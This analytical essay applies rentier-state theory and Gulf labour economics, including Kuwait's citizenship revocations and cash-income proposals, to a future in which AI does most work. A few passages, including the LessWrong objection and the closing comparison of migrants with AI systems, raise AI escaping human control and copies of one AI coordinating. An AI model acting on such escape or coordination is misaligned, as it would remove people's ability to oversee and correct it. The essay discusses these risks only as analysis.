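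An unemployment insurer in the Gulf can't easily check whether a dismissed worker who has returned to Kerala has found a job. It could instead pay a fixed amount for a fixed period once official records confirm the dismissal and departure, whether or not the worker finds a job. Some people would then receive money while working, but nobody would lose it by taking a job.

High benefits could also discourage people from looking for work. The cook in the earlier example earned $1,900 a month in the Gulf and could earn $420 at home, so a benefit of half the Gulf salary would be more than twice the local wage. Spreading the same total over a longer period would solve much of this problem. For example, the total from six months at $950 would pay $420 a month for more than 13 months.

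A fund shared with the country of origin could help people whom insurance misses, such as domestic workers and those on informal visas. The Philippines has a welfare fund for its overseas workers, with a membership fee of $25 per contract. If one member in ten lost a job during a two-year contract, the fees would provide only $250 for each worker who lost one. A tenth of a monthly 800-riyal levy would raise about $510 per migrant over two years, which at the same rate of job loss would provide $5,100 for each worker affected.

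Such a fund would need officials in both countries to agree on who qualifies, and either government could spend the money on something else. Migrants might also benefit little, as in Bahrain, where the unemployment fund takes contributions from them but has mostly helped citizens.

Retraining for migrants would probably also work better in their home countries. Hertog notes that Gulf employers offer foreign staff little training and expects more of it to happen in the countries of origin, as the Philippines and Pakistan have tried to do. Online courses could reach migrants while they still have jobs. None of these protections would help the people abroad whom firms stop recruiting because of AI, since they have no contract, savings or insurance to draw on.

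### Retraining citizens

Retraining works only if there is a job at the end of it. Suppose a course costs 30,000 riyals and raises the share of trainees who find work from 40% to 50%. Each additional job then costs 300,000 riyals, more than four years of pay at 6,000 a month. If AI later automates the new occupation too, the government has to pay for retraining again.

Oman reduced this risk by subsidising on-the-job training only when the employer agreed to hire the trainee afterwards. It financed the training with a 7% levy on migrants' wages. Bahrain has spent 80% of its labour levies on training and related support for citizens. Both levies make migrants or their employers pay for citizens' training, but the money runs short if firms replace migrants with software.

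Naufal wants private firms to help design AI courses and provide apprenticeships. Employers know better than a ministry which skills they need this year, though they may not know which tasks AI will take over by the time a student graduates. Shorter courses would at least waste less of students' time if employers guess wrong.

### Hertog's cash income for citizens

A cash income would give citizens a share of the country's wealth without tying it to a government job. In *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, Hertog (2020) proposes paying for it by raising energy prices and hiring fewer people for the state. Kuwait's energy subsidies alone could finance these monthly payments:

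- $700 for each adult citizen who does not work for the government
- $200 for each citizen who does, to cover higher energy bills
- $230 for each child

Hertog estimates that cutting the public payroll by 10% would add another $650 to the monthly payments for adults. The gap between Kuwaitis' public and private pay was then about $1,400 a month, so $700 would have closed half of it. More recent averages differ by only about 170 dinars ($550), though they are not adjusted for education or experience.

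The income would protect part of a citizen's standard of living whether or not they kept their job, but it would not make them cheaper to employ than software. Someone who receives $700 from the state might accept a salary $700 lower, but an employer could still save money by using an AI service that costs 100 dinars a month.

It would also make a ministry easier to automate. In the earlier example, software halved the work of ten clerks, and keeping the five who were no longer needed cost 96,000 dinars a year. If those five left and each received $1,350 a month (about 415 dinars), the state would pay them about 25,000 dinars a year instead. Each would lose almost 1,200 dinars a month until they found other work, so few would leave voluntarily. Hertog suggests extra payments to persuade them, but expects much of the saving to come from hiring fewer new staff.

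Citizens would receive only part of the benefit. BloombergQuint's *Want to reduce Gulf Arab reliance on oil* points out that companies could lower salaries because the state would top them up. Migrants would lose a little, since they would pay more for energy and get no grant. Hertog wants Kuwait to enforce its minimum wage so that the poorest migrants can afford the higher energy prices.

The biggest risk is that a government would start paying the income, then go back to creating public jobs, and could end up paying for both. Gulf governments created many such jobs during the unrest of 2011. Oman announced 35,000 government jobs, and a reported 37,000 citizens left private employers to apply. Bahrain announced 20,000 jobs in its interior ministry. A ruler who faced protests over AI would be under the same pressure to create jobs.

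The Gulf states where citizens most need a grant are less able to pay for one. Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have less oil income per citizen, and their young citizens can already no longer count on the government jobs their parents could expect, as Hertog (2023) explains in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE could afford a larger grant, but they can also keep hiring citizens into government jobs for longer, so they have less reason to start one.

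### Which reforms governments have reason to adopt

Citizens can press for protection even where they can't vote a government out. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) describes young people shut out of government jobs as a new social class with political weight. That weight gives rulers a reason to consider wage subsidies or a cash income. The hardest part is persuading people who already have public jobs that they won't lose from the change.

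Migrants have no comparable influence, so reforms that help them are more likely when someone else gains too. Letting migrants change employers freely has the broadest support on these grounds. The Middle East Institute argues that giving migrants and citizens equal job mobility would reduce Saudi unemployment. Firms can also benefit from such reforms. The research institute AGSI notes that a Bahraini permit that let migrants change jobs without going home gave employers access to experienced workers at lower recruitment cost. Bose argues in *Regulating Passport-Based Wage Differentials in the Gulf* that limited mobility and unequal pay encourage foreign professionals to leave, which gives governments that compete for them another reason to allow free movement between jobs.

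Foreign pressure and advice can help bring about reform. In August 2020, after working with the International Labour Organization, Qatar made it easier for migrants to change jobs. According to a case study for REF, the UK's assessment of university research, the reforms improved conditions for an estimated two million workers and were expected to raise productivity. Employers who depend on cheap, compliant staff still lose from such reforms, however. Limited rights for migrants are a precondition of the Gulf model, according to an opinion article from Inter Press Service. The reforms in Oman, Bahrain and Qatar suggest this claim is too strong, but Bahrain later barred migrants from changing employers during their first year.

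Funded savings are also realistic. They cost the state little, and a worker who receives the money on time is less likely to be stranded without the fare home. Longer grace periods for professionals fit governments' efforts to keep them. If a government extended grace periods for labourers and clerks, it could no longer remove unemployed people quickly and would see little benefit.

Insurance that pays migrants after they return home is harder to justify to citizens, even if migrants fund all of it. Bahrain's government can spend migrants' contributions on citizens because migrants claim so little. A shared fund faces a bigger obstacle, since the Gulf state would give up revenue to help people who have left.

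Countries of origin could demand such a fund as a condition of sending workers. But their workers compete for the same jobs, and Gulf employers could recruit elsewhere if only Nepal or the Philippines insisted. The countries would have more leverage if several of them made the demand together, and did so before AI and robots reduce employers' need for their workers.

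## What these societies suggest about politics under advanced AI

In Kuwait and Qatar, most citizens live comfortably even though private companies hardly need their work. That is evidence against the bleakest forecasts of life once AI does most jobs. But these citizens depend on rulers who can change their entitlements, and since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of at least 70,000 people. Migrants do most of the work that the Gulf economies need, yet they have far weaker rights than citizens. A state's need for people's labour therefore seems to protect them less than is assumed in several influential arguments about AI.

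### Kuwait as a model of a world without work

Several writers have treated Kuwait as a preview of an automated society. Selma Khalil's *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?*, in The Spoke, compared Kuwait to a society where everyone receives a basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. Barnard's *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?* describes a country where oil money pays for citizens' allowances, housing grants, schooling and health care while migrants do nearly all the work. Greenspun's *AI economy terminates as petrostate?* (2026) imagined AI and robots producing all of GDP and was fairly cheerful about the outcome, arguing that rulers of oil states house and feed most of their citizens, rather than expelling them, with the money the elite hasn't stolen.

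The comparison fits Kuwait and Qatar much better than Saudi Arabia, where most working citizens have private-sector jobs. Even in Kuwait, the comparison is imperfect. Thousands of unemployed Kuwaitis are waiting for the government jobs that Barnard calls guaranteed. Kuwaitis who have these jobs receive a salary rather than an unconditional payment, and some of them teach, nurse or run ministries.

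Mahroum (2019) argued that the Gulf would adapt to AI more easily than Europe because the desert can't support much more population growth, which makes machines attractive, and because Arab societies place more value on leisure. The population argument is plausible, since small states have the most to gain from needing fewer foreigners. The cultural argument is weaker, because a Kuwaiti who chooses a government job over a private one is responding to better pay and security, and many Europeans would do the same.

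### What rentier state theory predicts

The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for countries such as Iran that regularly received large payments from abroad. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* explains that Beblawi defined rent as income that comes from abroad, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. Luciani distinguished states that rely on taxing production at home from states that mainly hand out money they receive from elsewhere.

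The political argument is that a government's source of income affects how much power its citizens have. A government that depends on taxes needs people to earn money and pay some of it in tax, so it has to bargain with them. One with oil revenue can leave its citizens untaxed and spend the revenue on public jobs and subsidies. Citizens then have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money, and less power to insist on one.

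Gulf taxes raise less than 5% of GDP, compared with about 25% in advanced economies. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla nevertheless argues that the Gulf has moved beyond the rentier model, because oil matters less, governments have introduced some taxes and the region has huge state investment funds. Daoud disagrees. The oil price that the Gulf as a whole needs to pay for its imports and remittances rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. Daoud also considers the investment funds a new source of rent, because they bring in foreign income with little local labour. If such a fund earned most of its money from shares in AI companies, the government would be living on AI income, and its relationship with its citizens might hardly change.

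Gulf taxes also complicate the idea that taxation leads to representation. Rulers have presented new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners, and Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices only for expatriates. Levies on migrant workers raise money without giving them political influence. Paying for the state gives people power only if they can withhold the money or the government can't easily replace them.

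### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross (2001) ran the best-known test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations:

- Low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for democracy.
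- Oil money pays for stronger security forces.
- Oil wealth does not move people into the kinds of education and work that usually help them organise.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that comparing countries can confuse cause and effect. Monarchs ruled the Gulf before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income grew. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to harm democracy only around 1980, after governments had taken control of their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so the oil could not have freed rulers from depending on taxpayers.

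Oil makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Herb (2005) therefore argued in *No Representation without Taxation?* that a fair test of oil's effect on democracy should compare an oil state with the poorer country it would have been without oil. On that basis, Herb found no consistent evidence that rents harm democracy overall.

The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Oil states are therefore a better guide to how AI income would affect an autocracy than to how it would affect the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are.

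### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this theory to AI that can do almost any job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolting.
2. Once AI does the work more cheaply, people no longer bring in money. Governments tax AI companies and their business customers instead, so a better school no longer pays for itself through higher tax revenue.
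3. People without earnings find it harder to press their demands, while surveillance and armed drones make revolt less dangerous to rulers.
4. Governments and companies therefore stop investing in people, unless strong institutions make them continue.

The experience of these societies suggests that it is worth watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. AI will probably have a stronger effect on politics than oil, because it won't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

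*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because none of them can run without people. A state needs taxpayers. It also needs soldiers, who can refuse an order, and officials and judges, who can use discretion in applying the law. AI could take over all of these roles without trying to seize power, because governments and companies that kept people in them would fall behind their rivals.

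Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people may be rich but gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, and a more extreme one, in which people can't meet their basic needs and humanity might even die out. Redistribution does not solve the problem of influence, because if the state supports everyone from AI income, people depend on a state that no longer needs them.

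Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar are much closer to the milder outcome. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this when it uses Saudi Arabia and Oman to illustrate how AI income could harm citizens. It falsely claims that most people in both countries live in abject poverty. Its proposal to tax AI before governments lose interest in their citizens doesn't depend on that claim, but the Gulf is a poor example of the neglect it predicts.

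*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. The Gulf suggests that the decline might not be smooth, because people who are losing ground can react. When unrest spread in 2011, Oman and Bahrain promised tens of thousands of government jobs. Anyone forecasting gradual disempowerment has to explain why protest would stop working.

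A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* at the online forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that the scenario seems to assume AI stops improving just when it can do every job but isn't yet dangerous. If AI went on to escape human control, how governments share its income might no longer be the main problem.

AI may also produce less rent than oil. Rivals can't copy a country's oil field, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors. If competition pushed the price of AI close to its cost, much of the gain would go to customers through lower prices, and they wouldn't depend on the state to share it. The state would also have less AI profit to fund itself.

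### Why some rulers share the money

Oil income alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor.

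Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt, as Oman's sultan had reason to in the early 1970s, when he was fighting a left-wing insurgency in the southern region of Dhofar. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't find it reassuring. They point out that a ruler who has bought off the public can return to repression, and they expect AI to help rulers detect and defeat nearly every threat.

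AI surveillance could give rulers less reason to fund welfare. Suppose overthrow would cost a ruler $50 billion, and a welfare programme lowers the annual chance of it from 5% to 3%. The programme is worth up to $1 billion a year to the ruler (0.02 × $50 billion). If AI surveillance made overthrow much less likely, the same programme might lower the chance only from 0.5% to 0.3%, and would be worth up to $100 million a year.

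But AI could also make power more valuable. If overthrow now cost the ruler $500 billion, the programme would again be worth $1 billion. Citizens could keep their benefits while receiving a much smaller share of the country's income, as in Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome. The calculation assumes the ruler cares only about staying in power. Some rulers also care about their people or their reputation, but citizens can't make them care.

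Fear of revolt led Oman's rulers to provide public services that have lasted for half a century, so concessions made out of fear can be more than short-lived bribes. We cannot yet learn from the Gulf what happens when rulers lose that fear, because they still rely on human soldiers, police and officials.

### Kuwait's citizenship revocations

A state that gives its citizens generous benefits can still reduce the number of people entitled to them. Kuwait began a campaign of revoking citizenship in March 2024, starting with 11 people. By 15 April 2026, the total had reached 71,059, or 4.6% of the official citizen population, according to a count of government decrees in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*.

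Other totals for citizenship revocations differ. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) reports more than 50,000 since September 2024, and the interior minister gave a figure close to 50,000 in August 2025. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that 250,000 to 300,000 people, almost one citizen in five, could lose their nationality once dependants are included. Nobody has published a count that confirms this estimate.

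Kuwaiti authorities say they are protecting the integrity of Kuwaiti identity and reviewing every citizen's file, according to The National (2025). Publicly, they have focused on forgers and people with two nationalities, but New Lines Magazine found that most people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. The largest group was foreign-born wives of Kuwaiti men, and many of these women had given up their original nationality. An estimated 31,703 of them lost their Kuwaiti citizenship in two months around the end of 2024.

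Losing citizenship can also mean losing an income. One mother of a child with special needs had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives. After losing her citizenship, she feared she could no longer pay her rent. The interior minister said women in her position would get their privileges back only if they had a clean security file.

Wealth and fame have not protected people either. In October 2026, Kuwait revoked the citizenship of 415 people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). A decree in July had removed the citizenship of five exiled activists, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). In December, the government revoked the citizenship of another 33 people, according to Arab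 Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

Challenging a revocation of citizenship is difficult. Kuwaiti courts have usually treated citizenship as a matter for the state alone, and a 2026 decree widened the executive's powers to revoke it, even from people whose families settled in Kuwait before 1920. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Revised nationality law severely impacts human rights* (2026) adds that naturalised citizens and their descendants cannot vote or stand for office. During a United Nations review, Kuwait dismissed recommendations about the revocations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

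Kuwait's government may have revoked citizenships to save money. Fair Observer's *FO Talks* links the country's generous benefits to pressure to narrow citizenship when money is short. If a fixed sum is divided among 1.545 million citizens, removing 71,059 of them raises everyone else's share by 4.8%, and removing 300,000 raises it by 24%. Some supporters of the campaign had long accused naturalised families of coming to take the country's wealth.

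Politics is a better-supported explanation, though. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of Kuwait's ruling family who wanted to become crown prince needed parliament's support, so he registered large numbers of Bedouins as full citizens. Their share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. After Iraq's invasion in 1990, the ruling family wanted democratic legitimacy and foreign support, and Kuwait extended political rights to the children of naturalised citizens and later to women. The mass revocations of citizenship came after the emir dissolved parliament in 2024.

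The timing during the Iran war fits this pattern. The government stopped its weekly announcements when the war began, then revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people within days of the ceasefire. Officials may simply have been busy, but they also had more reason to keep the population united during the war. Kuwait's history therefore supports part of the argument about AI. Rulers included more people when they needed support and excluded people when they needed it less, although the support they needed was votes and loyalty rather than labour or taxes.

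Kuwait also had an influential elected parliament for much of its time as an oil state, but oil income meant the emir could dissolve it without losing the money to run the government.

### How far Norway is a model

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. Its state investment fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with working courts, a free press and a civil service with little corruption when it discovered oil.

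A model described by Princeton University supports the view that this order matters. Regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are more likely to develop diverse economies and strong institutions. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into dependence on one resource, which it may then struggle to escape.

Norway alone can't prove that institutions made the difference. *The Intelligence Curse* compares it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the LessWrong commenter objects that this proves little because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Masi and Ricciuti's comparison across many countries is better evidence, and it also suggests that institutions make the difference.

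The bigger limitation is that the Norwegian state still depends on its people for revenue. Oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue, and the rest includes taxes on work and spending. A Norwegian government that neglected schools would eventually collect less tax. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not that one would survive if its citizens' work became worthless.

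A country that wants to share AI income fairly is more likely to succeed if it settles the rules while most voters still earn wages and pay taxes. A later government would find it harder to raid a fund with published accounts and legally fixed payments than to cut a benefit that ministers set each year. But written rules protect people only as long as someone can enforce them. Kuwait, for example, suspended parts of its constitution in 2024.

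### Why migrants are a poor stand-in for AI

Barnard calls Kuwait's migrants "the human equivalent of robots". The comparison is useful for describing who does the work, but it leaves out most of what is at stake. Unlike a scrapped robot, a migrant who loses a job may have a family in Nepal and a recruitment debt. It is an open question whether AI systems could have interests of their own, but migrants certainly do.

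The comparison also breaks down in several practical ways.

| | Gulf states today | An economy run by advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does most private-sector work | Migrants | AI systems and robots |
| Who staffs ministries, police and courts | People, many of them citizens | Possibly AI systems |
| Where the state's income comes from | Oil, gas and investments | AI companies, if the country has any it can tax or own |
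| Where the payment for work goes | To workers, who spend it locally or send it home | To the owners of AI, energy and computing power |
| How the state removes a worker | It cancels a residence permit | Someone switches off a system, if people still control it and can do without it |

The most important difference between Gulf states today and a state with advanced AI is who staffs the government. Gulf rulers have given private-sector work to migrants but kept many citizens in ministries and security forces. Those citizens can leak information, work slowly or refuse an order. If AI did these jobs too, rulers would lose one of their remaining reasons to keep citizens content. The UAE's plan to give much government work to AI agents is an early step in that direction.

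Gulf states have also shown that they can remove even a large, well-established group of migrants. About 400,000 Palestinians had settled in Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990. Some Palestinians supported Iraq, and most of the community fled during the occupation or had to leave afterwards. Barnard's claim that Kuwait expelled all of them within two weeks overstates the speed and completeness of their departure, but Asians and other Arabs did take over their work.

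Removing advanced AI could be much harder than expelling migrant workers. A government could replace one company's system with another's, much as Kuwait replaced Palestinians with workers from other countries. But it could not remove all AI at once without stopping hospitals, banks and its own ministries. Gulf states already face a similar problem, because they can deport any individual migrant but could not run their economies without migrants. Migrants have not been able to turn this dependence into power, because they come from many countries, rarely have unions and can lose their residence if they lose their jobs. Copies of one AI system would share their training and could coordinate far more easily, so migrants' weakness is not evidence that advanced AI would remain under control.

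### How citizens fare when their work isn't needed

Gulf governments still pay for education, contrary to the prediction that rentier governments stop doing so. Kuwait funds free schooling and generous scholarships for study abroad, but the results are poor. Barnard reports that Kuwait ranks near the bottom in international tests, and that hundreds of scholarship students return home each year after a semester or two.

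Much of Barnard's evidence comes from teaching at one fee-charging school, and poor teaching could also explain the test results. But the account suggests a problem that Drago and Laine's argument leaves out. Even if a government keeps paying for schools, students may have less reason to learn when getting a public job depends little on what they know. Some Kuwaitis use their freedom well, and Barnard describes a thriving television industry and internationally known artists, but others accomplish little. A secure income allows both outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether people would flourish without work.

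How the state provides the income also matters. A public salary ties a citizen to a ministry, while an allowance can depend on officials' approval. A cash income guaranteed by law to every adult would leave less room for favouritism. But a government could still stop someone's payments by revoking their citizenship, as with any benefit reserved for citizens.

### How people outside the circle of citizens fare

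Migrants are in the opposite position from citizens, because the economy needs their work but the state has little reason to serve them. Drago and Laine argue that workers with valuable skills can demand good treatment, citing Silicon Valley's generous pay and free meals. Programmers there can move to a rival company, but migrants in Kuwait who try to leave an employer risk arrest, detention and deportation, according to the Global Detention Project (2026). Migrants in the UAE gained more from being needed once the 2011 reform let them change employers.

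AI would weaken even that limited power. *AI and the UAE*, a column in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, argues that Gulf rulers have long regarded migrant labour as a problem and may see AI as a way to reclaim their countries for citizens. If they succeeded, citizens might keep their benefits while migrants lost their jobs, their homes in the Gulf and any claim on the wealth they helped create.

Richer democracies could create a similar division. Gordon, in *UBI and Immigrants*, warns that a basic income for citizens alone could produce something like a Gulf state. Citizens could turn down unpleasant work, and the country would bring in foreigners to do it without giving them the same income. Advanced AI and robots might eventually replace those workers, who would still have no right to the income.

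Whole countries could also be left out when the gains from AI are shared. If the United States taxed its AI companies and paid the money to Americans, a family in Nepal would receive nothing, even if those companies' AI had replaced the family's main earner in Doha. Nepal could tax the use of AI at home, but that would raise little in a small, poor economy. A Gulf state with a large investment fund could at least buy shares in foreign AI companies.

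Sharing AI income among citizens would also make citizenship more expensive to grant. Suppose a country pays each of its 1.5 million citizens $10,000 a year from a fixed fund of $15 billion. Naturalising 100,000 long-term residents would reduce everyone's payment to $9,375. In a country funded by taxes, newcomers who work help to pay for the benefits they receive. If AI did nearly all the work, newcomers would add to the cost without adding much revenue, and existing citizens would have a stronger financial reason to refuse them citizenship.
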